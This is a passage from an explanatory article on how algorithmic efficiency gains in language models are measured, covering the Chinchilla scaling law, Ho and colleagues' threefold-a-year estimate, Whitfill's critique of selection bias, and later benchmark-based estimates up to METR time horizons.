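# Algorithmic efficiency progress in language models before and after 2022

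## What algorithmic efficiency is and how it is measured

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation a machine-learning method needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that needs half as much as its predecessor is twice as efficient. Language models have quickly become more efficient, but researchers disagree about the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Some of that spread is uncertainty, and the rest arises because researchers use the same term for different measurements.

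### Training compute and the scaling law

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training a computer feeds the model a long stream of tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token, a simple formula comes close:

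C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for 2 operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in full for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the formula was within about 10% of the full count for each.

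The usual number for performance is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Much later work on efficiency starts from this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by limited model size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated β at 0.37.

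Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate the law. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The fitted law gives it a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Too much of its compute had gone into size. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test this diagnosis, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used roughly the same compute (6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla). Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Although the design hardly changed, dividing compute better between parameters and data made training more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that this change cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the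 largest models of their time.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for, because small models are cheap to run. These models use more training compute than their performance requires, which makes them harder to compare with models from before the practice became common.

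### An efficiency gain as a shift of the curve

For a fixed set of methods, the curve of model performance against training compute slopes upward. A better method reaches each level of performance with less compute, which shifts the whole curve to the left. The factor by which it shifts is the efficiency gain. Epoch AI, a research institute that has produced several of the main estimates, explains efficiency this way and adds that the same shift also means better performance for a given amount of compute.

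Several kinds of change can move the curve, including changes to the architecture, or layout, of the network. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, which appeared in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, so training can process a whole passage in parallel. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

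Changes to the training process also affect algorithmic efficiency. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training covers the later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that shape how the model answers and reasons. Distillation means training a smaller or newer model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Better training text also shifts the curve, and most studies cannot separate its effect from that of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues say that their estimate includes both. Epoch AI prefers the phrase "software progress" for this reason.

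Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a similar calculation to estimate growth of about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative.

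Compute-equivalent gain applies the idea to a single technique. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare a model's scores with and without the technique at the same training compute, C. They then estimate C′, the training compute that would have produced the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a technique that improves the score as much as five times the compute would has a gain of 5. Davidson and colleagues warn that the gain is specific to the test used to measure it. Learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic, whereas five times the training compute tends to improve its performance on most tasks.

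The halving time, finally, is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. Some papers call it the doubling time of efficiency, which is the same quantity. If it is T months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/T). Modest differences in T compound quickly:

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Fall in required compute over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 5-fold |
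| 9 months | 2.5 | 16-fold |
| 8.4 months | 2.7 | 20-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 months | 64 | 260,000-fold |

A single yearly factor can describe efficiency progress only if the curve keeps its shape as it moves. If a new method also makes the curve steeper, the gain is larger for big training runs than for small ones.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much improvement the extra compute should have brought and crediting the remainder to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

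### Four quantities that share one name

The narrowest measure is the compute needed to reach a fixed loss on a fixed body of text. Ho and colleagues used it for models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved every 8.4 months, the source of the often-quoted "threefold a year". The measure's advantage is that text prediction was the same task in 2023 as in 2012. But few people care about a chatbot's loss on Wikipedia articles, and the measure excludes post-training by design.

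Frontier progress is the part of the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. It may be fairly small. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model. A developer who is catching up knows that the target is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI points out that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can bring a much smaller run up to that model's level, but it can't take a new run of 10^25 FLOP past it. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reach capabilities below the frontier without advancing the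 frontier itself. So if a laboratory matches last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, that doesn't show that efficiency at the frontier improves tenfold a year.

The price of a fixed capability depends on more than algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early example. In a public contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. By comparison, the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy fell tenfold over four years. Better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware also lower the price. For language models, the price is usually what a customer pays to run the model, so it also includes the seller's margin and the cost of inference (running a model after training).

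### From image recognition to language models

The first widely noticed figure came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network whose success on the ImageNet photograph collection set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained most of these networks from public code and counted the compute each one used before its five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time, which was AlexNet's score. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and they calculated that the compute required had halved every 16 months. Hardware gains at the original pace of Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same years. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the computation in each pass.

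The 44-fold figure is less certain than it looks. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown note that if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that sets the size of the training steps often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. The rate of progress also differed between tasks. In machine translation, a transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. The method also leaves out the advances that first made a capability possible. Because the measurement starts with AlexNet, it excludes AlexNet's own large improvement over its predecessors.

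*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted one formula to published results for more than a hundred image models, instead of using a single target. In the formula, accuracy depends on compute, data and the year of publication. The rate of progress is the number of months it takes for newer methods to improve accuracy as much as doubling compute would. The estimate was 8.95 months, equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from about tenfold down to 1.4-fold a year.

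Erdil and Besiroglu stopped using a fixed target because the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the target chosen, which matters for every later study. They used their fitted formula to compute the halving time at several levels of accuracy. It is 7.7 months at 60% correct first guesses, which is close to AlexNet's level, and 5.4 months at 84%. At 88% it is 0.67 months, which would mean a gain of about 250,000-fold a year.

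The last figure reflects the fact that the older methods could barely have reached 88% with any amount of compute, so it should not be read as a rate of invention. The scaling law for language models shows why. If a developer keeps the training text at Gopher's 300 billion tokens, as most did at the time, and only enlarges the model, the data penalty stays at 0.25 and the loss can never fall below about 1.94. Lowering the loss from Gopher's 1.99 to 1.96 this way takes a model about 20 times as large, and so 20 times the compute. Reaching 1.95 takes about 180 times the compute. As the target loss approaches the 1.94 floor, the compute required by the old method grows without limit, and so does the apparent gain of any method that removes the floor.

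An easy target therefore makes algorithms look unimportant, since scaling alone would have reached it, while a hard one makes them seem to account for nearly all the progress. Researchers studying language models use both earlier methods, which Epoch AI nicknames "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". The statistical method doesn't require choosing a target, but it assumes a formula that may be wrong.

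### What the 2022 divide marks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and commercial rivalry over language models followed. Some of the efficiency gain in later models did not come from this rivalry, because Hoffmann and colleagues had already published the Chinchilla result in March of that year. Still, the conditions of research changed, and there are two opposite expectations about how this affected efficiency.

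On one view, competition sped up the gains. More money and more researchers went into the problem, and a company that could train an equally good model for less had an advantage over its rivals.

On the other view, much of the added effort was wasted. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard model from growth economics in which the rate of progress rises with research effort raised to a power λ, the duplication parameter. Doubling the effort doubles the rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5, because teams repeat one another's work. Progress also uses up the easy ideas. Researchers could correct the balance between model size and training text only once, for example.

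Secrecy would make the duplication worse, since a company cannot build on a discovery that a rival keeps to itself. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* offers some support for this worry, finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. It concludes that part of the efficiency gain is proprietary and that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

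Secrecy also makes the measurements less reliable. Every method described above requires an estimate of how much compute went into a model, and as Epoch AI notes, outsiders often do not know this. Rivalry may have sped up discovery inside each company while slowing its spread between them. If so, the best laboratory's rate of progress would diverge from that of the field as a whole just as both became harder to observe.

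## How the estimate of threefold yearly gains was made

The estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year comes from a statistical fit to old results, not from retraining early models with modern methods. Ho and colleagues collected test scores for language models released between 2012 and 2023 and wrote a formula linking a model's score to its size, training data and publication date. They then worked out how fast methods must have improved for the formula to match the scores.

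### The models and their scores

Ho and colleagues gathered scores for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The scores cover three standard test sets: two versions of WikiText, drawn from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers had reported results on these test sets for years, so old and new models could be compared. Each score is a perplexity, which equals e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as in an even choice among 20 candidates.

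The fit used only models with a known perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training set size, which excluded models whose developers keep their size and training data secret. That left 231 models, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute. Ho and colleagues left out distilled and compressed models because they expected these to scale differently. In the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, so that papers reporting many similar models would not have too much influence.

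The scores are not perfectly comparable. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model based on OpenAI's GPT-3 design, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training set without changing its size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. In the fit, a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by only about 10%, so this one change in the training text had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expected this problem to affect only a few models in their data. They thought that differences in how researchers ran the tests mostly added noise, but accepted that researchers may have gradually adopted more favourable procedures, which would inflate the estimate.

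### Adding the date to the scaling law

The fit starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which has no date in it. Ho and colleagues brought one in by replacing the parameters N and the training data D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D is 0.69, effective data doubles every year. A model published in 2019 then learns as much from one billion tokens as a model published in 2018 learned from two billion. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the formula that they fitted:

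L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The constant E is missing because the data could not pin it down.

The fit estimates how fast each part of the loss falls over time and how fast it falls as the model or its training set grows. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the growth rate. Most of the later dispute about the study concerns this division, because an error in the estimated effect of size causes an error in the estimated rate of progress.

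A growth rate g corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 / g. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, g_N + g_D. In terms of doubling times:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C, the doubling time for effective compute, is the halving time that the study reports.

For data, the fitted yearly coefficient is 0.036 and the size coefficient is 0.040, so the growth rate is 0.90 and the doubling time is about 9 months. For parameters, the coefficients are 0.004 and 0.068, so the growth rate is only 0.06 and the doubling time is nearly 12 years. Adding the two growth rates gives an overall doubling time of 8.7 months. The published figure is slightly different because it is the median of many fits and these coefficients are rounded.

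Only the combined rate of progress was reasonably stable when Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models. In fits where more progress was attributable to parameters, less was attributable to data. The original coefficients imply that nearly all the progress came from using data better, or from using better data, but neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself.

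### The result, and how far it depends on the formula

The preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.7 times, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The interval comes from fitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the data and seeing how much the halving time varied.

Ho and colleagues chose this formula from about 90 variants. For example, some allowed progress in only one of the two terms, and others let the rate of progress differ between test sets. They held out one model at a time, fitted each variant to the rest of the data and checked how well it predicted the held-out score. In the variant they chose, A and B differ between test sets, while the exponents and the rates of progress are the same for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. Another variant did slightly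 better but used more parameters.

Several variants predicted almost equally well, so there was little reason to trust the preferred one alone. Pooling the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months and a much wider interval. Other checks changed how the formula treated the data:

| Version of the fit | Median halving time | 95% interval | Yearly factor at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7 |
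| Ten best formulas pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9 |
| With the constant E restored | 8.8 months | 4.2 to 18.7 | 2.6 |
| All models kept, allowing for similarity within a paper | 8.1 months | 2.9 to 13.8 | 2.8 |
| Repeated passes through the data counted, models with unknown passes dropped | 3.5 months | 1.4 to 20.9 | 11 |

A modest choice about which models to include can change the estimate a lot. In the last row, excluding about 90 models raised the median from under threefold a year to about elevenfold, although the interval still contains all the other medians. When Ho and colleagues kept those models and assumed that each made a single pass through its training data, the median returned to a doubling time of 9.1 months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

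The researchers rejected a simpler formula that used total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data. It gave halving times of one to five months, but it predicted missing scores far worse than any other variant. It also implied, absurdly, that a model with one parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would perform as well as one with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens.

Ho and colleagues also tried the "lines on a graph" method on their data, tracking the compute that later models needed to match a particular older one. That compute halved every 5.9 months when the target was OpenAI's GPT-2, every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These figures are in the same general range as the statistical estimate, but they did not rely on this method because the results varied so much between targets.

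### Where the 22,000-fold total comes from

Extending the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. This total is very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold, and reaching 22,000-fold requires about 7.5 months. Ho and colleagues calculated the total from their pooled estimate, which has a shorter halving time than their preferred formula.

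The researchers extrapolated the 22,000-fold gain, and no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. They pointed out that such pairs would be hard to find, since hardly anyone trained an early language model with enormous amounts of compute. They still called the extrapolation naive, partly because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Later experiments have offered a different explanation of the total, based on this difference between large and small models.

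Over the same period, physical training compute grew an estimated million-fold. Combined with the gains in algorithmic efficiency, this increased effective compute about 22 billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude, of which physical compute contributed 6.

A second calculation estimates how much of the improvement in actual scores came from each source. The result depends on the order in which the changes are added, because extra data helps a large model more than a small one. The calculation therefore uses Shapley values, a technique from cooperative game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. By this estimate, larger models and training sets account for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5% to 40%.

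The range is wide mainly because the share of improvement due to algorithms fell over time. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a 2016 LSTM, but about 13% between a 2018 transformer and Gopher in 2021. Ho and colleagues favored the explanation that developers had begun to increase compute much faster, rather than that invention had slowed. Because the algorithmic share can fall even while methods improve at a steady rate, it is a poor guide to whether rivalry sped up research.

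### How much the transformer contributed

The transformer was the largest architectural change in the period, and 103 of the 230 models in the data used it. To measure its effect, Ho and colleagues multiplied the formula's predicted loss for every transformer by the same constant. They estimated the constant by fitting the formula to the data, and it corresponded to a 4.6% reduction in loss.

In this fit, the loss falls very slowly as compute rises, so matching even a small improvement takes a great deal of compute. At a training budget of 10^25 FLOP, the estimated compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This would be about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over the nine years on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years' worth at the average pace.

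The estimate has weaknesses beyond its wide interval. Transformers are probably better than their predecessors at using long passages of text, and Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of the passages in the tests. They also tried to measure progress in non-transformer architectures alone. The median halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods were getting worse, so this result cannot show whether progress outside the transformer was fast, slow or absent.

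### The test for a change of pace

The basic formula assumes a constant rate of progress from 2012 to 2023. To check whether the rate had changed, Ho and colleagues added a term that applies only to models published from the start of a chosen year onward. This let them estimate separate halving times for earlier and later models. They repeated the test with cutoffs at the start of 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020.

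The median rate of progress was faster after every cutoff year than before it, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017 and marginal for most of the other years. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They also warned that the test had low statistical power, so it could easily miss a real but moderate change. The interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months even with all the models in one group, so splitting them in two leaves little precision.

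The result for 2017 is hard to interpret. The transformer appeared that year, and such a large improvement in architecture could show up as a faster rate, but the data contain relatively few earlier models, so the rate before 2017 is hard to estimate. If the transformer had been a one-off gain and progress had then slowed, the rate should have fallen after the 2018 cutoff, but it rose slightly.

None of this shows whether progress sped up in the competition that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The latest cutoff falls almost three years before that release, and the data end in 2023, so even a later cutoff would have had only about a year of models after it. The study offers a baseline for later estimates, but an imprecise one. If the true rate before 2022 could have been anywhere from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, a later estimate of fivefold would not by itself demonstrate an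 acceleration.

### The assumption of equal laboratories

The formula assumes that the efficiency of a model's methods depends only on its publication date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill (2025) showed why this assumption matters and pointed out that it is hard to believe if taken literally, since it rules out one company having better algorithms than another company, or than a university group, that publishes on the same day.

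To keep the algebra short, he considered models so large that only the data term limits them. Their loss then follows this equation:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

Here β_year is the yearly coefficient for data, and ε measures how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that date. The fit omits the last term because nobody observes ε. Omitting it would add only noise if ε were unrelated to the size of the training set, but the two are probably related, because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

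The direction of the error depends on how the quality of a laboratory's methods is related to the amount of data it trains on. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to data. This makes β too large, and because the rate of progress is β_year/β, the estimated rate is too low. If laboratories with better methods instead use less data, because they can win without paying for more, data looks less useful than it is. β is then too small and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill found both cases plausible and did not claim to know which is right.

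A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the estimate depends on this coefficient. Suppose that the leading models' capability rises by 1.0 points a year on some scale, while their training compute grows about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Let b, the compute coefficient, be the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds when methods stay the same. Compute then accounts for 0.6b points of each year's rise, and better methods account for the remaining 1.0 − 0.6b. Dividing this remainder by b converts it into orders of magnitude of compute.

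| Compute coefficient b | Points a year from compute | Points a year from methods | Efficiency gain in orders of magnitude | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 6.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

All three rows fit the observed trends in capability and compute exactly, yet a 30% error in b changes the estimate from 2.5-fold a year to 1.5-fold or 6.7-fold. The effect is this large because b enters the calculation twice. A lower b attributes more of the improvement to methods and makes each point equivalent to more compute.

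Compute and methods improved together, so the trends alone are not enough to estimate b. Estimating it requires comparing models of about the same date that used different amounts of compute. Those models often come from different laboratories, and differences in the quality of their software distort the estimate.

As evidence of the likely size of the error, Whitfill cited the Chinchilla experiments, which varied model size and training data but kept the algorithm fixed. The later replication attempt put β at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 0.04. If the experimental value is right, their rate of progress is about nine times too high, and the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. That is slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

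This is a weak argument for such a large correction, because the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Whitfill called it a first pass. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over much of that range, the Chinchilla law has a similar slope to an older scaling law with a far smaller exponent, so the two laws are hard to distinguish using their data.

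Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from the study to see how large the bias could be. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found for data, and gave each laboratory a random advantage or handicap. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the size of the training set was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and he cautioned against taking their exact values seriously.

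Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, has accepted the point. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he calls the assumption of equal software quality "clearly false" and the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different methods of estimation agree on this. However, Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on observing existing models, and methods that share a bias can produce the same wrong answer. To avoid this bias, he proposes running experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or using an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing the quality of their methods.

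### Corrections and a wider interval

Most people quote figures from the first version of the study, published in March 2024. Ho and colleagues revised many of them for the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their preferred formula now gave a halving time of 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3 months), or a 3.9-fold gain a year. Pooling the estimates across formulas gave 7.5 months, or threefold a year. The estimated compute-equivalent gain from the transformer rose from 7.2 to 9.6. The cutoff test and the 22,000-fold total did not change.

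The first version estimated that Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data gave a two- to fourfold saving in compute, which Epoch AI described as 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. In the later version, the saving is only 1.25-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6-fold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. At a halving time of eight months, that is about three to five months of progress.

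Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but according to Epoch AI it did not change the numbers very much. The interval changed more, because the researchers recalculated it with updated data. The abstract of the published version gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI now lists the estimate as threefold a year, with what it labels a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

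The upper limit depends a good deal on rounding. The unrounded lower bound on the halving time is 1.7 months, which would mean about 130-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues were sceptical of rates that fast. The interval, though wide, is probably still too narrow because it does not allow for differences between laboratories. It reflects the scatter in the data and the choice of formula, but every formula in the pool assumes that methods depend only on the date.

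## Estimates from models released since 2022

The threefold estimate comes from perplexity scores that end in 2023. For later models, researchers measured efficiency with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks for testing models. The best-known results are higher, at about 3.5, 6 and 10 times a year, but they measure something different from the threefold estimate.

### Why text prediction stopped serving as a yardstick

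Perplexity measures only the skill that pre-training teaches. After 2022 developers put much more effort into post-training, and in September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These methods can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that researchers now have to compare compute with benchmark scores, even though this also counts gains from better data.

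Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability, and the best models often exceed that range within a year or two. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of language understanding.

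### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula resembles one that psychologists use to compare students who sat different exams:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

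The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to help place the benchmarks on a common scale.

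The scale has no natural zero or unit, so WinoGrande's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit uses no information about training compute or release dates. If the capability scores already assumed a relationship with compute, the efficiency estimate would be circular.

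Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the same formula, but the fitting method is now Bayesian, so each model has a range of plausible values as well as a central score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, ECI scores have no meaning in isolation, and a model's score can shift when new results for other models are added.

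A single capability score doesn't show how a model's performance varies between tasks. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that involves identifying where photographs were taken. Developers may also train models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the scale separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and to other benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant.

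### How the sixfold estimate is calculated

To get from capability to efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the return to compute (the compute coefficient in the earlier toy example), and b now stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the ln F needed to reach the same capability falls by Δb/k, so the yearly efficiency gain is a factor of exp(Δb/k).

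Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe, to keep better methods from distorting k. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

With k fixed, they calculated b for every model with a known training compute and followed it over time among the most capable models. They excluded distilled models, whose compute figures usually leave out the larger model that taught them. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year:

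exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This comparison within families partly answers Whitfill's objection to the 2024 study. Differences in quality between laboratories cannot distort k when every model in the comparison comes from one laboratory and one recipe. But the method assumes that Meta's return to compute also applies to OpenAI, Google and everyone else, and even Meta's own families disagree:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
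|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

As in the toy example, the overall trend does not determine which value of k is right. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, it adds k × ln 5 to capability each year, which is 0.29 units with the LLaMA value, 0.32 with LLaMA 2 and 0.19 with LLaMA 3.1. Adding the rise in b gives a total of 0.58 or 0.59 units in every case, close to the observed 0.55.

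Ho, Denain and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, since it was much higher than earlier estimates and they could not explain why. As far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models in that family. They kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it, so their range for the yearly gain runs from 1 to 50.

### Other methods applied to the benchmark data

The paper also contains several alternative estimates:

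| Method | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Main method, models with the highest b at each date | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Distilled models included | 5 | not given |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models together, models with the highest b | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20 | 7 to 40 |
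| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

Estimating k from all the models at once uses much more data, but newer models tend to have more compute, so the fitted line attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. This makes k too high, at 0.22, and the efficiency gain too low. The regression that includes the release date gives an efficiency gain of 20, but it can hardly separate the effects of compute and methods, because compute increased as methods improved.

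For the direct comparison, Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the "lines on a graph" method to narrow bands of capability. They considered this less reliable than their main method. Each band contains few models, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

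Every version also assumes that better methods raise b and leave k alone, which they did not have enough data to test.

### An estimate from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

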